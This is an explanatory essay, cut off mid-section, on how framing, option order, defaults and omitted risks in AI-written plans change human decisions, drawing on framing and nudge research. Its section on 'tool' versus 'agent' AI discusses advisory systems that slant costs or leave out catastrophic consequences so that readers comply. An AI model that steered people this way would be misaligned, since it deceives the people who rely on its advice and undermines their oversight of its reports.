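# How the framing, ordering and omissions of AI-written plans and recommendations affect what people decide

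## What can the presentation of a plan change, and how is the change measured?

People often choose differently when their options are described, ordered or pre-selected differently. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have studied this for decades, and they call the way options and information are arranged for a decision "choice architecture". Their work now also applies to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because people increasingly ask them to draft plans. A plan is a written course of action, with steps or options, that a reader adopts, changes or rejects. A recommendation is advice to take one particular option, and a plan may contain several recommendations. The concern here is how much the reader's decision depends on the writing when the facts stay the same, and how much of that dependence remains after an expert has reviewed the text.

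In an invented example, a clinic has to replace its patient-records software, and the manager asks a language model for a plan. The clinic can switch everything over in one weekend or move one department at a time over six months. The weekend switch saves about 400 hours of staff time. Of the twenty other clinics that have tried it, eighteen reopened on time on the Monday and two reopened late. At three of the twenty, some laboratory results went missing for several days.

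The model could write this up in three different ways, using only true sentences in each. It could open with the 400 hours and then mention the eighteen clinics that reopened on time. It could put the weekend switch at the top of the list and close with a note that the supplier will book the weekend unless the manager objects by Friday. Or it could cover cost, timing and staffing in full without mentioning the missing laboratory results.

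Opening with the gains is framing, and researchers distinguish two kinds. Equivalence framing states the same fact in a different way, such as "2 of 20 reopened late" instead of "18 of 20 reopened on time". *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) gives the example of 5% unemployment and 95% employment. Emphasis framing stresses some true considerations over others, so the versions are not logically equivalent. A plan does this when it leads with the hours saved, although the strain on reception staff is just as real. Druckman's example is a Ku Klux Klan rally, which a speaker can present as a matter of free speech or of public safety. A framing effect is the change in choice that either kind produces.

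Putting the weekend switch at the top can cause an order effect, a change in choice caused by where an option or fact stands in a sequence. Order can matter a good deal even when the wording stays the same. In a survey Druckman describes, 36% of respondents agreed that the United States should let Communist reporters in to report the news as they saw it. The figure was 73% among people who had first answered whether a Communist country like Russia should let American reporters in. Druckman considers this closer to emphasis than to equivalence, because the Russian question brings to mind even-handedness, a consideration in its own right. The categories overlap, and a real plan will usually mix them.

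The Friday note makes the weekend switch the default, the option that takes effect if the reader changes nothing. Dropping the laboratory results is an omission, which means leaving out a risk, cost or alternative that bears on the decision. Economists study this as persuasion by choosing what to disclose. From the page alone, a careful manager can turn "18 of 20" into "2 of 20", reread the list from the bottom or notice the deadline, but would need another source to learn the missing laboratory results.

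### Is a system safer if it only gives advice?

In the clinic example, the model produced text and the manager did everything else. Some people have seen that division of labour as a safeguard. *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". Both calculate which action would score best on some measure, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely consequences and the other options that scored well. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can ask for another. He granted that a tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option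 first. But he saw no reason to expect deliberate trickery from software with no overall quantity to maximise, and he thought a very capable AI would be far safer as a tool.

The usual reply is that the person decides from what the system wrote. Any large calculation can be summarized in many ways, and something has to select among the summaries. If designers select for summaries that lead to good outcomes, a false summary scores well when it brings the reader to the right action. If they select for summaries that readers find clear and agreeable, awkward risks will tend to be cut. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute had argued earlier that even a question-answering AI needs goals in order to decide how to think, an answer that Karnofsky quoted and found vague. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of the passage for discussion, made a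 sharper objection by imagining a tool asked for peace on earth. Its report consists only of an instruction to press Enter, and two years later only the crickets are left. The human made the decision, but the report had left out that consequence.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, made the dispute more exact by asking what the advice is optimised for. Suppose the clinic's weekend switch is worth 10 if the manager adopts it and 0 otherwise, and that a frank plan persuades 45 managers in 100 while a slanted one persuades 70. If designers score each plan by the results it brings about, the slanted plan averages 7.0 and the frank one 4.5. If they score it by how well things go once a manager has adopted it, both plans get 10 and slanting gives no advantage. Drexler expects a system optimised in the first way to distort costs, benefits and risks so that fallible clients comply.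 He proposes that systems offer options with different trade-offs and let people choose among them.

This seems right, but a score of 10 to 10 also means that nothing in the target favours the frank text, so slant that enters in another way will remain. Competition is one way it could enter. Drexler says that if developers compete and measure success by demand for their systems' output, the most appealing advice will win, and it will often be harmful. He also suggests that a decision maker short of time could scan a menu of excellent options and make a quick, gut choice. The order of the menu would probably matter most in that situation.

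### From a difference in choices to a number

Researchers measure the effect by randomly assigning people to different versions of the same material and comparing what they choose. The shift is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares choosing an option under two versions. If 70 of 100 managers adopt the weekend switch after one version and 45 of another 100 adopt it after a second, the shift is 25 points. This is a net figure, since some managers may have moved the other way. It is also rough, because with 100 readers per version the 95% margin of error is about 13 points on either side.

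Many studies record ratings or sums of money instead of a yes or no, so reviewers who pool them use Cohen's d, the size of an effect in standard deviations. A d can be turned back into points with one assumption. Suppose each reader has some inclination to adopt the plan, that these inclinations follow a logistic curve (close to the familiar bell shape), and that readers above a threshold adopt. The standard logistic curve has a standard deviation of π/√3, about 1.81, and so

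log odds ratio = d × π/√3.

The odds are the share who adopt divided by the share who do not, and the odds ratio compares the odds under the two versions. For d = 0.68 the log odds ratio is 1.23, which means that the odds rise by a factor of about 3.4. If half the readers adopt under the plainer version, the odds there are 1 to 1. They become 3.4 to 1 under the other version, or 77% of readers, a shift of about 27 points. The same d yields fewer points when nearly everyone, or nearly no one, would have adopted anyway:

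| Cohen's d | Shift from 10% | Shift from 50% | Shift from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 6 points | 14 points | 4 points |
| 0.43 | 10 points | 19 points | 5 points |
| 0.68 | 18 points | 27 points | 7 points |

The table's conversions can be checked against a real result. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets that compared an option people had to opt out of with the same option when they had to opt in. The average d was 0.68. In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no choice, the average difference was 27.24 percentage points. This is close to the table's figure, but partly by luck. The paper computed d from percentages with a different formula, an arcsine transformation, which gives 31 points when 0.68 is converted back from a starting point of 50%, and the studies may not have started near 50%. Conversions like this are accurate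 to within a few points at best. The studies also tested single choices with a pre-set answer, which are very different from a plan with several steps.

The individual results also varied. Of the 58, 46 were clearly positive, ten were statistically indistinguishable from zero and two were clearly negative. A broader review of choice architecture reported an average d of 0.43, but Data Colada, a blog on research methods, argued that averaging such dissimilar studies produces a meaningless number. Other critics of that review argued that the true average might be as low as zero after correction for publication bias, the tendency of positive results to be published more often. A d converted into points is best read as the size of effect that some studies found under their own conditions, not as a prediction of what the next plan will do.

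### Two meanings of surviving expert review

Suppose an experienced hospital administrator reviews the clinic's plan before anyone acts on it. Saying that the effect of presentation "survives" that review can mean two things, and studies tend to measure only one.

The expert ratio measures whether the wording moves experts as much as it moves other people. It is the shift among experts divided by the shift among less experienced people in the same study. If the gains-first version moves newly hired managers by 25 points and veteran administrators by 10, the ratio is 0.4. A ratio of 1 means that experience made no difference, and a ratio above 1 means that the experts moved more. The ratio is unstable when the shift among less experienced people is small. If they move by 3 points, an expert shift of 2 points gives a ratio of 0.67 and a shift of 4 points gives 1.33, but both results may be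 noise.

Researchers also measure whether experts repair the text. The pass-through rate is the share of a draft's errors and omissions that remain after review. If researchers remove 20 known risks from a set of plans and the reviewers restore 13, seven are still missing and the rate is 35%. Researchers have to know the faults beforehand to calculate the rate, so they usually plant them. The rate also counts a trivial gap the same as a deadly one unless researchers weight the faults by severity.

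A low figure on one measure does not imply a low figure on the other. An administrator who has seen many software changes may make the same choice whether the page shows "18 of 20" or "2 of 20", and still never think to ask about laboratory results. Another reviewer may restore every missing risk and then approve whichever option was listed first.

### When a shift is not an error

Calling every shift a mistake by the reader assumes description invariance, the principle that redescribing the same options in equivalent ways should not change what a person chooses. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) argue in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that this principle rests on two assumptions that often fail.

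A person can be rational without having a complete ranking of the options. Suppose a clinic manager counts patient safety between two and three times as heavily as speed, and has never needed to be more precise. A plan that scores 5 on safety and 5 on speed beats one that scores 4 and 6, whatever the exact weight. Against a plan that scores 4 and 7.5, it loses if the weight is 2 and wins if the weight is 3. The manager's values don't decide this second comparison, so either choice is consistent with them, even if the wording tips it. The manager has made no error, but the effect of the wording still matters, because whoever words the plan is deciding the close calls.

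The other assumption is that equivalent descriptions carry the same information. A treatment with 85% survival logically has 15% mortality, but listeners know that speakers choose their words for reasons, so the choice of description can itself be informative. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the case of ground beef labelled "75% lean" or "25% fat". On one account, shoppers take "75% lean" as a hint that ground beef is usually less lean than that, and it is sensible of them to use the hint. Defaults can work similarly. Jachimowicz and colleagues found them more effective when people took them as a sign of what the person who set them would advise. This is even clearer with emphasis framing, since the writer may be stressing a consideration because it is the important one.

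It is unclear how far this defence applies to AI-written plans. It depends on frames following the patterns of ordinary speech, in which people tend to mention what is unusual or what they favour. Readers who draw an inference from a language model's choice of "85% survive" gain real information if the choice follows those patterns, but are misled if it comes from a general tendency towards positive wording.

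So measuring the size of a shift does not settle whether it is harmful. Druckman lists several standards scholars use to call an influence manipulation: people rely on incorrect or biased information, choose differently than they would with the best information available, or act against their own interests. Applying any of these standards requires knowing what the person would have chosen if better informed, which researchers can rarely observe. Omission is the easiest case to test, because researchers can restore an omitted risk, show the full plan to another group, and count how many still adopt it.

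## How much does describing the same facts differently change the choice?

The standard demonstration that wording can change a choice is a short problem about an epidemic. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease with an expected death toll of 600. The students had to choose between two programmes and take the estimates as exact. One group of 152 read about lives saved, and a separate group of 155 read about deaths:

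| Version | Sure programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | A: 200 people will be saved (72% chose it) | B: a 1/3 chance of saving all 600, a 2/3 chance of saving nobody (28%) |
| Deaths | C: 400 people will die (22%) | D: a 1/3 chance that nobody dies, a 2/3 chance that all 600 die (78%) |

Saving 200 of the 600 leaves 400 to die, so A and C are the same programme. B and D are also the same, because saving nobody means all 600 die. Anyone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D. Yet the share choosing the sure programme fell from 72% for A to 22% for C. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

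### Prospect theory, with the numbers put in

Tversky and Kahneman explained the result with prospect theory, their account of how people evaluate risky options. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and the wording helps set that point. "Saved" suggests a starting point at which all 600 people are dead, so survivors count as gains, while "die" suggests that everybody starts out alive, so deaths count as losses.

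The value curve flattens in both directions. The first 200 lives saved feel like more than the next 200, and the first 200 deaths feel worse than the next 200. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman fitted a formula to choices about money: a gain of x has the value x^0.88, and a loss of x has the value −2.25 × x^0.88. Applied to lives, purely as an illustration, it gives:

- Lives saved: the sure 200 is worth about 106. Saving 600 is worth about 278, and a third of that is 93, so the sure programme wins.
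- Deaths: the sure 400 is worth about −438. Losing 600 is worth about −627, and two-thirds of that is −418, so the gamble wins.

Loss aversion, the best-known part of the theory, plays no role here. Its factor of 2.25 multiplies both options in the second version and cancels out, so the change in choice comes entirely from the bend in the curve.

The margins are small, but the theory's other component widens them. People don't weight an outcome by its exact probability, and Tversky and Kahneman held that they give moderate and high probabilities too little weight. If a reader treats 1/3 as 0.30 and 2/3 as 0.60 (invented figures), the gamble's value falls to 84 in the first version and rises to −376 in the second.

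Decision weights also affect how people judge plans that unfold in stages. Tversky and Kahneman described a game with a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, where the player would get either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45. Players had to choose before the first stage, and 74% chose the "sure" $30. Another group saw the same odds multiplied out, as a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45, and only 42% chose the $30. The first group apparently judged the options as if they had already reached the second stage. A plan that describes a result as "guaranteed once the pilot succeeds" can lead readers to make the same mistake.

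Splitting a decision in two can harm people's choices even more. In another problem, people chose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and at the same time between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of these people, 73% chose the sure gain and the risky loss. Together, those choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The risky gain and the sure loss give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether people win or lose. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined odds and amounts to another 86 people, all of them chose the better pair.

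### Rival explanations

Prospect theory makes an awkward prediction about the disease problem. Saving nobody has a value of zero, so deleting the words "a 2/3 chance of saving nobody" should leave the framing effect as it was. Anton Kühberger and Carmen Tanner tested this in 2010 with 558 people and four environmental scenarios. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions*, report the shares that chose the gamble:

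| What the gamble's description includes | Gain version | Loss version | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both possible outcomes | 30% | 61% | 31 points |
| Only the non-zero outcome ("all saved" or "all die") | 52% | 48% | −4 points |
| Only the zero outcome ("nobody saved" or "nobody dies") | 23% | 78% | 55 points |

Removing the supposedly worthless words eliminated the effect. Zhou and colleagues replicated the main findings with 1,119 Chinese participants. The findings also held when the researchers varied the probabilities and when one option was about 20% better than the other on average.

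Fuzzy-trace theory, which Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed, predicts this pattern. It holds that people reduce numbers to the simplest gist that separates the options. In the gain version, the gist is "some people saved" against "some saved or none saved", and people choose the sure programme because saving some is better than saving none. In the loss version, it is "some die" against "some die or none die", which favours the gamble because none dying is better than some dying. Without the zero outcome, both options reduce to "some", so the gist no longer favours either one.

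Other explanations hold that readers interpret the text sensibly. Data Colada describes David Mandel's argument that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". The sure programme would then be better than the gamble in the first version and worse in the second, so the majority would be right both times. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argue that the choice of frame also gives readers a hint, because a writer who reports 200 saved suggests that this is more than expected.

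### What happens when the text gives both sides

Druckman (2001), in *Evaluating framing effects*, gave respondents the survival version, the mortality version or a version that combined the two. In the combined version, the sure programme meant that 200 people would be saved and 400 would die. The framing effect between the first two groups was about as large as in the original study, but it disappeared in the third group. Druckman proposed the combined version as a baseline because it comes closest to showing what people prefer without the influence of a single frame.

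The reason the effect disappeared is less clear, because the combined version both adds the missing number and puts a positive word next to a negative one. If only the number matters, a writer can remove the effect by completing every statistic. But a complete table that describes every outcome in terms of success could still influence the choice if the wording matters too.

Michael DeKay, a psychologist at Ohio State University, has separated the two possibilities by giving both numbers in each version while keeping its vocabulary. In the gain version, 200 people will be saved and 400 will not be saved. In the loss version, 200 will not die and 400 will die. Earlier studies, which typically showed complete descriptions to fewer than 100 people, had usually found no framing effect. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly (but Only Partly) From Mismatched Option Descriptions* (DeKay and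 Dou, 2024) reported one, but in a small group. In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (2026), DeKay repeated the experiment with 1,697 American adults, who each made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the usual incomplete descriptions, 23.8% chose the gamble in the gain version and 47.5% in the loss version. With complete descriptions, 25.0% chose it in the gain version and 34.9% in the loss version.

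Completing the numbers therefore reduced the effect from 24 points to about 10. This fits Druckman's result, because his combined text also mixed the vocabularies. The remaining effect counts against the "at least 200" reading as a full explanation, since a complete description leaves no such ambiguity. The versions of fuzzy-trace theory that DeKay tested don't predict it either. One model did account for it, on the assumption that "400 people will not be saved" sounds milder than "no people will be saved". DeKay used the same data to estimate how much milder it sounds, but the estimate also worked on the two earlier samples.

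Most people in this experiment preferred the sure option under both of the usual descriptions, by 76% to 24% under one and by about 52% to 48% under the other. The change in wording shifted nearly a quarter of the choices but did not reverse the majority preference, whereas in 1981 it did.

### Three kinds of framing and their average effects

In 1998 Irwin Levin and colleagues divided equivalence framing into three kinds, and the evidence for them is very uneven. In risky-choice framing, as in the disease problem, one option is safer than the other. Attribute framing describes one property of something, such as beef that is 75% lean or a treatment with 85% survival. Goal framing presents either the benefits of doing something or the disadvantages of not doing it. In his paper on citizen competence, Druckman cites an experiment in which women were more likely to examine their breasts after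 reading that not doing so lowers the chance of finding a treatable tumour than after reading that doing so raises it.

Risky-choice framing has the most research behind it. Kühberger pooled 136 papers with 230 effect sizes in 1998, and he and Alexander Steiger did another meta-analysis in 2018 that corrected for publication bias. The Many Labs project had 36 teams rerun the disease problem and pooled all their results, regardless of outcome. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) covers 146 experiments on moral decisions, with 49,564 participants. For goal framing, Daniel O'Keefe and Jakob Jensen pooled studies of persuasive messages. The last column below uses the logistic conversion from the previous section and is only a rough guide.

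| Evidence | Cohen's d | Shift from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Kühberger, 1998 | 0.31 | 14 points |
| Steiger and Kühberger, 2018, corrected | 0.52 | 22 points |
| Many Labs, disease problem | 0.60 | 25 points |
| McDonald and colleagues, uncorrected | 0.50 | 21 points |
| McDonald and colleagues, corrected | 0.22 | 10 points |
| O'Keefe and Jensen, goal framing | about 0.10 | 5 points |

Correcting for publication bias normally lowers an average, but Steiger and Kühberger's corrected estimate was higher than the 1998 figure. McDonald and colleagues found few small studies with weak results, and a suspicious cluster of studies just past the threshold for statistical significance. Their correction added 93 hypothetical missing studies and cut the average by more than half. A large replication that reports all its results is more trustworthy than either correction, so the best guide for the disease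 problem itself is the Many Labs figure, which is about half the original effect. A later survey of over 100,000 participants from 49 countries found an effect about the same size as the Many Labs figure.

The average is less certain for decisions other than the disease problem than these sample sizes suggest. Of the 243 effect sizes that McDonald and colleagues compared by scenario, 116 came from the original disease problem, 91 from modified versions of it, and only 36 from other scenarios.

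DeKay and colleagues addressed part of this problem in 2022 by varying the task. They changed what was at stake (human lives, animals, crops or money), the size of the outcomes, the probabilities and how the text expressed them, the order of the options and the layout. The effect appeared across almost all the variations and averaged about 26 points. The main exception was probability. The effect was smaller when the gamble's probabilities were extreme, such as 1% or 99%, than when they were moderate, and *Probabilities and the Risky-Choice Framing Effect* replicated this finding.

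Attribute framing is the kind of framing that most resembles an ordinary sentence in a plan, but nobody seems to have pooled its effects across subject areas. A meta-analysis of 25 studies on food found an average effect of d = 0.47. Positive wording made people like the food more (d = 0.82) but hardly changed their intentions to buy or eat it (d = 0.05). If that holds elsewhere, studies that only ask readers to rate a plan will overstate how much wording affects adoption.

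Goal framing has the weakest support. Other reviews' findings agree with O'Keefe and Jensen's. One review, covering 24 randomised trials on cancer prevention and detection, found some short-term effect on detection behaviour, but none on attitudes or intentions about prevention. Wording a plan as "acting now will save money" rather than "waiting will cost money" probably makes little difference.

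### Relative risk, absolute risk and number needed to treat

The same change in a health risk can look larger or smaller depending on which statistic describes it, even when the tone stays the same. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of a heart attack over five years from 4 in 100 to 3 in 100. That is a relative risk reduction of 25%, an absolute risk reduction of one percentage point, and a number needed to treat of 100, meaning that 100 people must take the drug for five years to prevent one heart attack.

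In 1995, Janet Hux and David Naylor asked outpatients whether they would take a preventive drug, describing its benefit in different ways. 88% agreed when given the relative reduction, 42% when given the absolute reduction, and 31% when given the number needed to treat. The 57-point gap between the first and last formats is larger than the framing effect in the original disease problem.

Part of this effect comes from missing information rather than wording. A reader who knows only that a drug cuts the risk by 25% can't work out the other two figures without the starting risk. The same 25% could mean a fall from 40 in 100 to 30, or from 4 in 10,000 to 3. A patient who is keener on the drug after reading the relative figure may be assuming a higher starting risk. A business plan that promises to "halve late deliveries" without saying how many are late now has the same problem.

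### A plan that gives only success rates

Plans often report how often an approach worked and leave the reader to subtract. DeKay's experiment is the most useful evidence on this habit, because he also tested descriptions that gave only the good half or only the bad half of each option. The shares choosing the gamble were:

| What the text states | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording |
|---|---|---|
| Both halves of both options | 25% | 35% |
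| Only the good half of both options | 37% | 52% |
| Good half of the gamble, bad half of the sure option | 62% | 82% |
| Bad half of the gamble, good half of the sure option | 11% | 21% |

Giving only the success rate for every option favoured the riskier one here, by 12 points in one vocabulary and 17 in the other, even though it looks even-handed. One plausible reason is that "a 1/3 chance of saving 600" leaves out the outcome in which everyone dies, while "200 people will be saved" leaves out only deaths that are certain under that option. Only about 60 people per vocabulary saw the success rates alone, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

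Mixing success and failure rates had a much stronger effect. When the text gave the gamble's success rate and the sure option's failure rate, the gamble gained 37 to 47 points compared with the complete description. A writer could produce this mixture unintentionally by copying each figure in the form its source used.

In the clinic example, a plan that gives only on-time reopenings for both methods should therefore push some managers towards the weekend switch, the riskier of the two. The push is probably smaller than in DeKay's experiment, because his participants chose between options that were equal on average and had no other information, while a manager also has costs, staffing and experience to consider. A 90% success rate is also closer to the extremes, where the effect shrinks. If the plan gives on-time reopenings for the weekend switch and late ones for the gradual move, the push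 should be much larger, even though every figure is correct.

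## How much do order, defaults and the set of options change the choice?

A writer can decide which option takes effect if nobody objects, which comes first and what else appears beside it, all without rewording any description. Defaults have produced some of the largest effects in this research. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) reports a 2003 experiment by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein in which 82% of participants agreed to be organ donors when they had to opt out, 42% when they had to opt in and 79% when there was no default. Most of the gap therefore came from the opt-in version, where agreement was 37 points lower than with no default. In the opt-out version, it was only 3 points higher. If plans work the same way, calling a safety step "optional" will reduce support for it more than building it in will increase support.

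### Why people keep the default

Keeping a default saves people the work of deciding and the work of changing it. A default can also look like advice, because people assume that whoever set it had a reason. It can also become the reference point, so that switching away from it feels like giving something up.

Loss aversion matters here, although it played no part in the disease problem. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the clinic manager values the 400 staff hours saved by the weekend switch at 10, and the lower risk of the gradual move at 15. With no default, the manager prefers the gradual move. If the supplier has already booked the weekend, changing to the gradual move means losing those hours, and in Tversky and Kahneman's formula a loss counts 2.25 times as much as a gain. The manager now weighs a loss of 22.5 against a gain of 15 and keeps the weekend switch.

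In one of three experiments reported in *Partitioning default effects* (Dinner, Johnson and colleagues, 2011), people chose incandescent light bulbs over compact fluorescent ones about twice as often when the incandescent bulbs were the default. The researchers concluded that reference points can play a major role in default effects. In their explanation, people first think of reasons to keep the default, which makes it harder to recall reasons to leave it.

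The average effect of d = 0.68 that Jachimowicz and colleagues reported is based on 73,675 people and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.83. The effects of individual defaults vary much more than that interval for the average. Defaults worked better in consumer decisions than in environmental ones. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *The Nudging Effect of Default Options*, found stronger effects in Western than in Eastern cultures, and for money than for health or the environment. *Meaningless Means #2* (2022), a Data Colada blog post by Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons, describes one of the weaker cases. Economists travelling to a conference could pay to offset their carbon emissions, and 39% paid when they had to opt in, compared with 44% when they had to opt out of paying.

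Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had stronger effects in studies where people took them as advice and in studies where people saw them as the status quo. In Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, they call this partial support for their theory, which had also predicted stronger effects where keeping the default was easier. The studies differed in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that varies one cause at a time.

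### What counts as a default in a written plan

The Friday deadline in the clinic's plan is a real default. A line that reads "Recommended: weekend switch" isn't one, because nothing happens until the manager replies. The line still works as advice, and if the rest of the document is written as though the switch will happen on a weekend, that may also become the reference point for judging the other options. Both the advice and the reference point should still have an effect in plain text.

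Effort is a weaker reason to accept the default in an AI-written recommendation, because much of the effort of switching comes from forms and buttons. White cites a company where 86% of new employees joined the retirement plan when enrolment was automatic and 50% when they had to sign up. Telling a model "the second option, please" takes no longer than telling it "the first". Effort matters more if the model has planned the weekend switch in twenty steps and the gradual move in two lines, because anyone who chooses the gradual move then has more planning to do. It also matters more when software will carry out the plan unless somebody stops it, or when the default is a pre-filled box, as in the systems physicians use to order drugs and tests.

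Some of the best-known figures also include people who never made a decision. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues note in *The effectiveness of nudging* (2021) that organ donor registration rates are nearly 60 percentage points higher in European countries that presume consent than in those that require people to agree. Many people registered under presumed consent have probably never thought about donation, whereas a manager who reads a plan at least knows there is something to decide.

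Defaults also do less when people must repeat a behaviour. In comments for *The real problem of that nudge meta-analysis*, the psychologist David Yeager puts the effect of one-off defaults at about d = 1, compared with 0.10 to 0.15 for interventions meant to keep people going to the gym or studying over several months. Booking the weekend commits the clinic once, while the gradual move needs every department to do its part over six months. A default at the start probably has little effect on the department that moves last.

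### Why the average nudge says little about one default

Defaults are one kind of "nudge", a change in how a choice is set up that leaves people's options and financial incentives largely the same. Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies of nudges and found an average effect of d = 0.42 after removing outliers, or 0.31 assuming moderate publication bias. For defaults alone, the uncorrected average was 0.62.

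Two groups reanalysed the data and reached a very different conclusion. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, combined many statistical models of how positive results might have been published more often than others. Their corrected average effect was 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults, it was 0.12, and the evidence was about evenly balanced between some average effect and none. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got average effects between −0.01 and 0.08, but they named defaults as one of the few exceptions to their doubts.

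Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* disputes Maier's correction, arguing that it pulls real effects towards zero twice. First, the method assumes that small effects are likelier than large ones. Second, it gives half the starting weight to models in which the average effect is exactly zero. If the true average is 0.20 and the data are weak, the first step could shrink the estimate to 0.10. The second would then shrink it to 0.05 if the zero-average and nonzero-average models end up with equal weight.

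Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) also questions the assumption that nudge effects are spread symmetrically around their average. Of the observed effects, 91% were positive. A bell curve centred near zero fits such data only if researchers obtained a great many negative results and left them unpublished. The data fit equally well if most nudges do almost nothing, a few do a lot, and hardly any backfire. The post reports that the positive effects alone average 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model. This is weak evidence that nudges work on average, because the positive half of any bell curve has a positive average. With a centre of exactly zero and the estimated spread of 0.5, that average would be 0.40. The symmetry objection is stronger, but it shows only that the near-zero average depends on an assumption, and the true average remains unknown.

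Government trials avoid much of this problem because researchers can see all the results. In *RCTs to Scale* (2020), DellaVigna and Linos compared 26 published trials with 126 trials by two teams that apply behavioural science in American government. The average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in the published trials and 1.4 points in the government ones. The published trials were also much smaller, with a median of 484 people per version, compared with about 10,000 in the government trials. In the final version of the paper, DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap in effects to selective publication. According to Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons, removing one doubtful study of organic bananas lowers the published average to 6.4 points, which is still far above the government average.

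We can't use the 1.4-point figure to estimate the effect of the clinic's Friday deadline, because DellaVigna and Linos left changes of default out of their main comparison. The government teams could rarely make such changes, and their trials mostly tested reminders, simpler letters and comparisons with other people.

The food studies in the review by Mertens and colleagues show why Data Colada objects to such averages. They range from a menu that put vegetarian dishes in a separate section (d = −0.24) to a cafeteria that served larger portions of pasta (d = 3.08). The pasta figure depends on what the researchers measured. Customers who finished the dish all had the same score, so scores varied little, and dividing by that small variation inflated d. When the outcome is calories in the whole meal, the same experiment gives a d of about 0.80. Neither figure helps to predict what a manager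 will do about a booked weekend. The closest evidence comes from one-off choices with a default set by somebody the chooser trusts, and even those results range from 5 points for the carbon fee to 40 for organ donation.

### Does the first option on a list have an advantage?

Readers may favour early items, which get their freshest attention and set the standard for the rest (primacy), and may also favour late items, which they remember best (recency). In a 1959 study by Norman Miller and Donald Campbell, timing affected which side of a court case had the advantage. The first side had it when people took in both sides together and judged a week later, but the second had it when a week separated the two sides and people judged straight after the second. Both ends of a list can also benefit at once. In a 2011 study of café menus by Eran Dayan and Maya Bar-Hillel, dishes were up to twice as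 popular at the beginning or end of their category as in the middle.

Limited search can produce an order effect even if position has no influence on judgement. Suppose that after each option a reader goes on to the next with probability 0.7. The chance of reading option k is then

0.7^(k−1).

Everybody reads the first option, but only 49% read the third, 24% the fifth and 4% the tenth. A good plan in tenth place is rarely chosen because so few people read it.

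Research on randomised rankings suggests that much of the effect of order on choice comes from which options people look at. Raluca Ursu (2018) studied searches on the travel site Expedia in which the hotels appeared in random order. Hotels near the top got more clicks, but once people had clicked on a hotel, its position made no difference to whether they booked it.

Experiments on opinions are harder to interpret. In 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson gave undecided voters in the United States and India a mock search engine that showed the same web pages in different orders. They reported that putting pages favourable to one candidate first could shift preferences by 20% or more. The percentage is relative to the candidate's starting support, so a rise from 50 to 60 voters in 100 counts as 20%. Epstein and Ji Li found similar effects in 2024 on questions outside elections, such as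 fracking, but Epstein had also led the original study. In a preregistered 2021 study, Tim Draws and colleagues showed people with mild opinions a balanced set of results and varied how strongly the order favoured one side. The order made no measurable difference to attitudes. Their exploratory analysis suggested that attitudes followed whichever view was more common among the results people read.

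Order probably matters little among three options on a single page, and much more for a risk on page nine. But people can still treat a ranking as advice when they read everything. In 2005, Thorsten Joachims and colleagues reversed Google's top ten results for some users, who still favoured the high positions even though the results there were now less relevant. The effect also depends on how much people already care. California randomises the order of candidates on its ballots, and Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai found in 2008 that being listed first did not significantly help major-party candidates in general elections, but did help candidates in primaries, where voters can't rely on a party label. In a chatbot's list of books, putting sponsored titles first had only a small effect.

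Language models may be less sensitive to position than people, at least when choosing songs from a list. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) showed 13 models the titles of 48 unfamiliar songs in random order and had them pick four to examine. Most models picked about equally from every position, and only two small ones, Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini, had a modest preference for the top. People in a 2006 experiment with a similar list favoured the top much more strongly, although they listened to different songs and chose how many to try. Even with those differences, it would be unwise to test a plan's layout on a model and assume that order will affect human readers as little.

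The 2006 data also show how order can make chance differences in early popularity last. One version of the site showed how often others had downloaded each song but arranged the songs randomly in a grid. In that version, the correlation between the choices of the first 30 people and those of everyone who came later was 0.32. It was 0.72 in the other version, which listed the most downloaded songs first. The change from grid to list may account for part of the increase. A system that ranks plans by how often earlier users chose them could reinforce early choices in the same way.

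### A third plan that exists to flatter the second

People may judge two options differently once a third appears, even if nobody wants the third. Suppose the clinic's plan contains these options, again with invented figures:

| Plan | Staff hours | Clinics where results went missing |
|---|---|---|
| A: everything in one weekend | 600 | 3 of 20 |
| B: one department at a time | 1,000 | 1 of 20 |
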